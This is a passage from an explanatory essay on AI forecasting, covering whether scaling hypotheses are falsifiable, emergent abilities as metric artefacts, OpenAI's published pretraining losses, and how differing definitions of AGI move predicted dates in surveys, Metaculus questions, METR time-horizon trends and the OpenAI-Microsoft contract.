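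Rushing and Gomez-Lavin nevertheless call the weak hypothesis "falsifiable yet uninteresting", because few people care about loss for its own sake. People mostly care about it because they expect lower loss to bring new abilities. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, defends this expectation by arguing that a model can predict text well only if it captures the reality that produced the text. There is some evidence for his view. Language models trained on the board game Othello, for example, developed an internal representation of the board that influenced their moves. But even if Sutskever is right, forecasters can't use his argument to predict which ability will appear at which loss.

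### The strong hypothesis

In the strong version, new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Some researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find this too broad because it would also cover a child's speech, which develops over years from single syllables. They prefer two criteria from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). The ability must go sharply from almost undetectable to nearly perfect, and it must be hard to predict when this will happen.

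The second criterion makes the hypothesis unfalsifiable. Someone who expects larger models to gain abilities that nobody can name in advance has not said which abilities will appear, or at what size. A new ability in the next model would seem to confirm the hypothesis, but the lack of one would not refute it, because a later model might still gain one. Cognitive scientists also talk about emergence, but they start from abilities that people are known to have and ask what produces them, so their explanations can turn out to be wrong.

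The strong hypothesis combines two claims, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism fits the first better than the second. The first is that some new ability will appear at some size. No number of disappointing models can refute it, because it specifies neither the ability nor the size. The second is that nobody can predict when an ability will appear, which one successful advance prediction would refute. A record of such predictions would therefore count against the claim that emergence is unpredictable, and it would give believers in scaling the specific claims they have lacked.

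### How a metric can create a jump

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the arithmetic scores of OpenAI's GPT models, which had seemed to jump once the models reached a certain size. An answer had counted as right only if all of it was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the jump disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing models by choosing a suitable metric.

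This can happen when small errors compound, a point Lawsen raised in the dispute over Apple's puzzles. On the same assumptions, a model that gets each of ten steps right with probability p gets the whole task right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
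| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model gets three more steps in ten right, but its score for whole answers rises by only 11 points. Between 0.80 and 0.99, it gets fewer than two more steps in ten right, but the score rises by almost 80 points. A small test would make the jump look even sharper. At 0.50, the model has about a 91% chance of failing every question on a 100-question test, and its developers might well record that it lacks the ability.

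The word "mirage" fairly describes what happens inside such a model, which improves gradually throughout. It describes the user's experience less well, because a delivery firm that needs all ten steps to be right does go from a tool that usually fails to one that usually works. Anyone who had tracked the individual steps could have predicted that change. The example doesn't explain every sudden change, though. Compounding errors at a fixed rate did not account for the collapse on Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say that Schaeffer and colleagues' result doesn't rule out all emergence.

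Multiple-choice tests distort measurements of progress in another way. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% will choose it if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%, even though its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. As models grow, probability shifts among the wrong options in ways that are hard to predict, which helps explain why individual benchmark scores are less regular than loss.

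### Predicting scores before training

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it recorded predictions of how well the model would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer marks by running tests. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The GPT-4 report describes the predictions as accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group, and OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems.

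OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate rather than the raw scores. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in the ten-step example into addition. For the last four rows of the table, the negative logarithms of the whole-answer probabilities are about 2.2, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The 2.2 already shows clear progress to come, while the equivalent raw score of 11% might not.

One task in the same report asked models to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extrapolated from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

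Later forecasts had mixed results too. Researchers used small models to predict how two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight benchmarks. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, where scores also varied more between successive saved versions of the same model. With errors that large, a forecast of 80% is weak evidence about whether a model will pass an 80% threshold, but a score of 50% would still be strong evidence against the forecast.

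Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two approaches. One predicts a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or the computation used to train it. The other first predicts a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, and then converts it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, which keeps the score between zero and the maximum. A forecast based on release dates assumes that everything developers change from year to year will keep changing at about the same pace, so it isn't strictly a prediction about scaling. If it fails, we can't tell from the failure which of those things slowed down.

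All these forecasts are about tasks that somebody had already chosen and smaller models could partly do. Predicting an ability that no current model shows is harder, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came close to trying in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the losses of OpenAI's models and argued that developers should compare their progress by loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of his figures: GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

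The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is a fair summary of Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint. Pachocki's forecast specifies a loss but no ability, so almost any impressive result at 0.69 could count as transformative. Pachocki could make it falsifiable by predicting, for example, that OpenAI's first model with a loss of 0.70 or lower on the same data will fully solve at least 15% of a new list of open mathematical problems, given one prompt per problem.

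### Would "latent planning" make the strong hypothesis testable?

A prediction about scaling also needs a precise definition of the ability that is supposed to emerge. Latent planning is a good candidate because researchers can look for it inside small and large models without arguing about whether the output seems clever.

Hanna and Ameisen's results fit the idea that planning grows with model size, since accuracy in choosing between "a" and "an" passed 80% only in their largest model. But they observed this pattern after choosing the models and the task. To test the strong hypothesis, someone would need to name a size in advance. For example, a proponent could predict that a model from the same family with at least 30 billion parameters will plan the lead-up to a rhyme. Models with up to 14 billion parameters barely did this. The prediction would fail if the larger model reached a new rhyme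 no more often from a line written for that rhyme than from an ordinary line.

If the prediction failed, a believer could still say that planning will emerge at 100 billion parameters, so the result would refute the prediction but not the broader view behind it. But the definition makes it clear when a believer has revised the prediction. It also weakens the claim that abilities arrive without warning, because Hanna and Ameisen found early planning mechanisms in two mid-sized models that still usually chose the wrong article. Anyone who had looked inside those models might have predicted the improvement in larger models.

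### What counts as scaling?

"Scaling" needs a definition as much as "planning" does. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that progress through larger pretraining "may be hitting a wall", while companies turned to "reasoning" at answer time. One reader could conclude that scaling had failed, and another that it had moved to a different stage.

Suppose in 2023 an optimist predicted that scaling would produce language models that can plan, and a sceptic predicted that it wouldn't. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved nearly all the problems in a planning test that earlier models had mostly failed. Both could claim to have been right, because neither had said what developers would be scaling.

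Loss measurements help separate the possibilities because they measure the model before reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o, an ordinary LLM, with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

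| What the optimist meant by scaling | Does o3's gain over GPT-4o count? | Who was right about reasoning models? |
|---|---|---|
| More computation in pretraining | No. The loss hardly changed. | The sceptic, if the claim was that pretraining alone hadn't done it. Whether much more pretraining could have done it remains open. |
| More computation in pretraining or reinforcement learning | Yes, so far as the gain came from more reinforcement learning and not a better way of doing it | Probably the optimist |
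| More computation at any stage, including while answering | Yes, including any gain from longer reasoning | The optimist, but the prediction was less informative because more kinds of progress could fulfil it |

Pretraining still made a difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137 on the same index, ten points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was larger than o3 and had a better loss, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The index is Anthropic's own, and the models were tested under different settings, so small differences may mean little.

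In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much of models' progress doesn't show up in their loss. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its loss before reasoning training. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

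Trends over time are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies began to focus more on reinforcement learning. The timing alone is weak evidence that these changes caused the acceleration, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

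#### When the method improves

Some progress doesn't count as scaling under any of the three definitions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped establish scaling laws for language models in 2020. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new records. "Scaling produced these abilities" is therefore a poor description of what happened, unless better methods also count as scaling. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his statement doesn't mean that companies could manage with less of it.

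Separating the gains from scale from the gains from better methods is difficult, because some methods work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a company adopts that design and moves to the larger size, part of the gain depends on both changes and cannot be assigned wholly to either.

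### OpenAI's loss record

The losses that Pachocki published seem at first to contradict the weak hypothesis, because they improved too fast. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The losses cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same data from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital reports that other reasonable fits to the trend give an acceleration of between four and ten times.

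If computation grows by the same factor every year, a power law implies that loss falls by slightly less each year. A sudden acceleration is therefore surprising, but it doesn't refute the law. The law relates loss to computation for a fixed training method, while the METR graph plots loss against time, and OpenAI could change both its method and the size of its training runs. A version that allows for better methods is

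L = E + a × (C × G)^(−k),

where G is how many times more efficient training has become since some starting date. Researchers call C × G "effective computation". Loss can fall faster because C grows faster, because G does, or both, without any change in k.

If k = 0.1 and, for simplicity, E = 0, then reducing a loss of 0.90 by 0.022 requires 1.3 times as much effective computation, and reducing it by 0.156 requires 6.7 times as much. The same law fits both years. With k = 0.05, the figures become 1.6 and 45. A factor of 45 would be hard to believe without a large increase in computation or an unusually productive year of research, so the true values of C and G could still count against the law if OpenAI published them.

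Large improvements in G are plausible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter some estimates almost tenfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested public methods directly by training small models with designs and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so their combined effect was a factor of about 44. They caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

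The cause of the break in early 2026 is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would explain why, as Mowshowitz points out, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, as Pachocki thinks they may do from 2027, the fast decline could continue. Loss figures for the next few models should help to distinguish these explanations.

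The break could also be partly an artefact of the measurements, a possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI concedes that its test data is small. Newer models train with more emphasis on code, which could make them look better on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the graph. Ivanov got much the same results for open models with web text as with code, which makes the worry about code less serious. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The two companies measured loss on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

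The record gives less support to treating loss as a complete measure of ability. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index accelerated when OpenAI's loss did. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer, so either ability or loss can improve without the other. If they are right, a forecaster who knows only a future model's loss is missing a large part of what determines its abilities.

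To test the weak hypothesis directly, a company would freeze its data, model design and training procedure, train models with 1, 10 and 100 times some amount of computation, and publish a predicted range for the loss at 1,000 times before starting that run. A loss clearly above that range would count against the law for that method. OpenAI's graph doesn't provide such a test for either period. The nearly flat years could reflect a failing law or a company that wasn't using more computation, and the steep months could reflect more computation, better methods or both.

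## How far does the definition of AGI move the predicted date?

A prediction about AGI depends on what its author means by the term, whereas loss and benchmark scores are measurable. In one large survey, changing the wording moved the median date by 69 years. In other cases the effect is a few years or even months, partly because its size depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve.

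### What the leading definitions leave open

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, compares this definition with Wikipedia's in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Wikipedia defines AGI as a type of AI that "would match or surpass human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks".

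Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used terms other than AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) asked about HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

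Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", and expected such AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Its description, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, includes the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

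| Term | Which tasks? | Compared with whom? | At what cost? | Do bodies count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Not stated | Unclear, since much paid work is physical |
| AGI (Wikipedia) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Humans in general, and matching them is enough | Not stated | Apparently not |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Less than the workers | Apparently, because of "every" |
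| FAOL | Every occupation, ignoring aspects where being human is itself an advantage | Human workers | Less than the workers | Yes, since surgeons and truck drivers are included |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Most disciplines, and all the interfaces people use for digital work | Nobel Prize winners, and matching them is enough | Not stated | Only as far as it must "interface with the physical world" |
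| TED-AI | Virtually all tasks | Top human experts | Not stated | Unclear, since Lifland and colleagues also describe it as automating all white-collar work |

None of the six definitions includes a success rate, so it is unclear whether an AI accountant that beats human accountants on average, but once a year reports a subsidiary that doesn't exist, would count as outperforming them.

"Most" is the hardest word in OpenAI's definition to apply. If desk workers made up 40% of the workforce and earned 55% of the wages, an AI system that outperformed all of them, and nobody else, would do most of the work measured by wages but less than half measured by number of workers. Under the second measure, AGI would not arrive until robots could do some of the other jobs. HLMI also depends on cost, so a system that operated better than any surgeon for $10 million a patient would count towards OpenAI's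 definition but not towards HLMI.

(*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a different approach and scores AI systems on abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human cognition.)

### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The 2022 dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

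If the definitions are read literally, the two dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, and coordinating them is another task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the same is true of every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the finding surprising and discuss it as a framing effect, in which the way a question is asked changes the answer.

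In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 researchers also expected full automation to come much later than HLMI, with a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

The question's design suggests two possible explanations. The 774 people who answered the full-automation version in 2023 had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they gave a date for every occupation. Picturing a surgeon at work may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. The word "task" may also suggest something short that a person does at a computer, while an occupation includes physical work, difficult customers and responsibility for mistakes.

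Some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, although the instructions said "Think feasibility, not adoption". It's an easy mistake to make. A report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which is what the instructions ruled out. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

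The published results don't show which explanation is right, but a new survey could test this by putting the HLMI question to researchers after asking them about the same four occupations. If their median moved from the 2040s towards the next century, the examples would explain much of the gap. If it hardly moved, the wording of the definitions would be the more likely cause.

Quoting 2047 as "what experts think" without the other date is misleading, because both dates come from the same survey and the questions are nearly synonymous. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

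#### How old the survey is

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described this as the most recent large survey of experts. The researchers surveyed answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models came out, and they may well predict earlier dates now. Readers can easily mistake their forecasts for 2025 opinions because a journal published the survey in October 2025.

More recent forecasts come from much smaller groups. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones, which shows how far a definition moves the date when the same people answer. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters expect this in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The second is TED-AI, and their estimates of the chance that it arrives before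 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Changing the definition of AGI from "research" to "virtually all tasks" lowers these forecasters' estimate for 2027 from "likely" to about even odds. The gap between the two milestones is small because they expect automated researchers to speed up later progress. Someone who doubts that would put the milestones much further apart, even with the same date for the first.

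Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and have the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### The weaker and stronger questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, tries to avoid the problem by listing tests. Its weaker AGI question asks when a single system will be able to do four things:

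- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges talk to a program and a person and try to tell them apart;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

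The stronger question also requires a robot. Its criteria include assembling a model car, scoring highly on a broad set of exam questions and solving problems from a programming benchmark called APPS. These are listed in a copy of the question on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger one, so the definition moves the date by about three years. The uncertainty about when the stronger question's criteria will be met is larger than that gap. The middle half of its forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

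Both medians have moved a good deal. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for the weaker question, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 has passed, and a later Metaculus reading was June 2028. The stronger question's median was April 2033 in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy, so it moved more than two years closer within months.

#### Waiting for an Atari game

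The weaker question is still open largely because of its Atari game criterion. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported in February that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, considered the other three criteria met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4.

These results come from three different models, but the question requires a single system. Metaculus's administrators have also interpreted the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is harder to pass than fooling people in casual conversation. A more recent model could probably pass all three tests, but someone would have to run them all on that model.

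Montezuma's Revenge made more sense as a requirement when Metaculus opened the question in 2020, because video games were then a central test for AI systems that learn by trial and error. The leading companies now care much more about code, mathematics and office work. The forecast is therefore partly a prediction of whether any company will have its general-purpose model learn the game. If none does, the question can stay open for years while AI does things that the question's author would have considered far harder.

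The stronger question can be resolved by a demonstration, by a developer's credible statement that its system could meet the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The alternatives to a demonstration keep the question from staying open just because nobody ran a test, but they also mean it could be settled without anyone building the model car.

### What a threshold does on METR's trend

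METR's time horizons make it possible to calculate how far the choice of AGI threshold moves the predicted date. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers find a model's horizon by estimating how long each task takes a skilled person, then fitting a curve for the model's chance of success against that time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

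Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours in November 2026, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. If AGI required a horizon of H hours, and the trend continued, the wait in months would be

3.6 × log₂(H / 27).

| Suppose AGI means a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person | Hours | Doublings needed | Months from November 2026 |
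|---|---|---|---|
| a working month | 167 | 2.6 | 9 |
| a working year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 |
| a 40-year career | 80,000 | 11.5 | 42 |

These figures illustrate the effect of choosing a threshold. They are not a forecast of AGI, because nobody defines AGI as a horizon on software tasks, and the trend may not last.

Raising the threshold from month-long to year-long tasks makes the tasks twelve times as long but delays the predicted date by only 13 months. The delay depends on the doubling time as well as on the threshold. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, and at that rate the same change would add 25 months. The definition therefore matters less to forecasters who expect rapid exponential progress than to those who expect slow progress. This may be part of the reason Lifland and colleagues' two milestones are so close together.

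#### Changing the tasks instead of the length

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold difference in horizon corresponds to almost exactly a year, which gives a rough way to compare other choices.

METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the field with the shortest horizon had one a thousandth as long as software's, and it grew at the same rate, a definition of AGI that included that field would be met three years later than one that didn't.

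In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a related comparison using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 corresponds to a delay of 18 months, and a factor of 41 to 19 months. The delay would be longer if Naam is right that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons between June and October.

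METR gives reasons to expect such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. Its human testers also start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster, so a figure like "27 hours of human work" depends on how well the person knows the project.

Measurement errors move the predicted date less than the definition of AGI does. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the predicted date by about four months either way.

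Changing the test can still make an old forecast hard to judge. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, then called her software forecasts much too conservative. The longest horizon in November was 27 hours, close to her January forecast. But METR had added harder tasks by then, because its old ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so it isn't clear whether the match reflects a good forecast or a tougher test.

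### Does AGI already exist?

Around the start of 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra was among those who disagreed.

The case that AGI has already arrived rests on the plain meaning of the words. Current AI systems are artificial, they are intelligent by most tests that people use on each other, and they are general in a way that chess programs never were. The software designer Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. On this view, people who say AGI hasn't arrived have raised the standard from an ordinary person to an expert in everything, which no individual human is.

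Cotra objects that being able to do short tasks isn't the same as being able to do a job. She pointed out that Opus 4.5 couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit. She thinks better prompts or software wouldn't have fixed this, because AI agents lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. A worker who did hour-long tasks brilliantly but remembered nothing the next day wouldn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

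Cotra had the stronger argument about Opus 4.5 under OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to be "highly autonomous" and refers to work. Most work lasts longer than a test question. Matuschak's claim is also reasonable under his own definition, which requires only broad competence at short tasks, so the two claims don't contradict each other.

Models have improved a great deal since, but the November results show the same weakness. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's description of "powerful AI" requires Nobel-level ability in most disciplines. The year's mathematical proofs are evidence about only one discipline, so even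 if they are Nobel-level work, they don't establish that powerful AI has arrived on schedule.

Cotra doesn't much mind if people say that AGI exists, because she thinks the term is too vague to argue over. She suggests a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could keep the power on, repair their hardware, build new chips and go on copying themselves if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years, and expects that many people who say we already have AGI would find that prediction crazy.

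If she is right about those people, we learn very little about what someone expects to happen by asking them whether AGI exists. A person can say yes and expect modest change, or say no and expect machines to be able to run the world without us by 2036.

Forecasters can also avoid defining AGI by predicting what people will say. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose's forecast that at least one AI company will claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check that by reading the news, though a company may make or avoid the claim for reasons unrelated to its models.

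### AGI as a term in a contract

For several years, one of those reasons was a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

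The companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened, and "most economically valuable work" was a poor basis for a legal dispute. Their solution changed twice:

- In 2023, they agreed that AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported this in December 2024.
- In October 2025, they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under these terms, OpenAI would go on sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end on the same event or in 2030, whichever came first.

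The profit test is the closer of the two to an operational definition because profit can be measured. But it depended on what the systems were *able* to earn, which leaves room for argument about profits that haven't been earned yet. It also has poor construct validity as a test of intelligence, since a narrow product with enough customers could pass it and a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away could fail. The expert panel could consider the abilities themselves, but the companies' public announcement didn't say what standard the panel would apply.

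In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they announced a new agreement, under which Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the payment rate remains 20% and that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before calculating what the two companies owe each other.

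Willison takes this to mean that the clause no longer has any effect, and the published terms support him, although the full contract isn't public. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried defining AGI by a sum of money, then tried having a panel decide, and finally settled on fixed dates.

### Is there a single threshold to cross?

A more basic objection to all these dates is that AI systems don't approach human ability evenly across tasks. They passed people at arithmetic long ago, can now do some software tasks that take a person more than a day, and still do badly at some things that people find easy. If abilities are this uneven, there is no single moment at which AI becomes "human-level" for a forecast to predict.

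This is a strong objection to definitions that rely on an overall level of ability. Suppose a system is superhuman at 70 of 100 kinds of task, average at 10 and hopeless at 20. Whether it is "generally" as able as a person depends on how much weight we give the 20 it is hopeless at, and no experiment can settle the weights. The word "most" in OpenAI's definition has this problem, as the example of the desk workers showed.

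A definition of AGI that requires expert performance at *all* tasks can still be applied when a system's abilities are uneven. The system meets the definition when it reaches expert level at the last remaining task, so the tasks don't need to be weighted. A single task at which experts still beat the system is enough to refute the claim that it is AGI in this sense.

Under this definition, the last ability to be achieved sets the date. If a system can do everything except fold laundry, it isn't AGI, and the forecast depends on when a system will be able to fold laundry. The weaker Metaculus question has the same structure on a smaller scale, since a system that meets every other criterion but can't play Montezuma's Revenge doesn't qualify. Writing "virtually all" allows for trivial exceptions, but someone then has to decide which exceptions count as trivial.

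An "all tasks" date can also come too late to be useful. AI could automate most research, or put millions of people out of work, before it outperformed every expert at every task. Someone planning for such an effect needs a date for the abilities that would cause it. Lifland and colleagues focus on the ability to do AI research, while Cotra, who worries about AI systems taking over, focuses on what those systems would need to survive without people.

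## Can people who disagree about AGI agree on a test in advance?

People with different definitions of AGI can still learn from each other's forecasts if they find a crux, a claim that would change a person's wider view if it proved false. They then need a test of that claim that both sides accept before either knows the result. Some forecasters have done this, at least in part, while others have named no result that would count against their views.

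### The crux of general reasoning

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), by the LessWrong forum writer eggsyntax, asks whether LLMs are capable of general reasoning. If they aren't, and neither scaling nor better surrounding software fixes this, AGI is at least one major breakthrough away. If they are, scaling could plausibly lead within a few years to an AI system that does a researcher's job, as Leopold Aschenbrenner had recently argued.

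As eggsyntax noticed, some people called the disputed ability "reasoning" or "system II thinking", some called it "planning", and François Chollet, who created the ARC visual puzzles, called it "intelligence". By general reasoning, eggsyntax meant careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in unfamiliar situations. "Planning" mostly referred to the careful, step-by-step part, and Chollet's "intelligence" to coping with the unfamiliar, so evidence that LLMs can plan might not affect Chollet's view.

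Readers who disliked the definition, eggsyntax added, could substitute whatever reasoning the test problems required. That comes close to an operational definition, but it makes the crux depend on the choice of problems. There were three kinds: Blocksworld, ARC, and the scheduling of trips and meetings. The scheduling evidence soon weakened. A commenter found a meeting problem that left out a travel time needed for the official solution, and a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik. (The numbers work only if a day of travel counts for both cities.)

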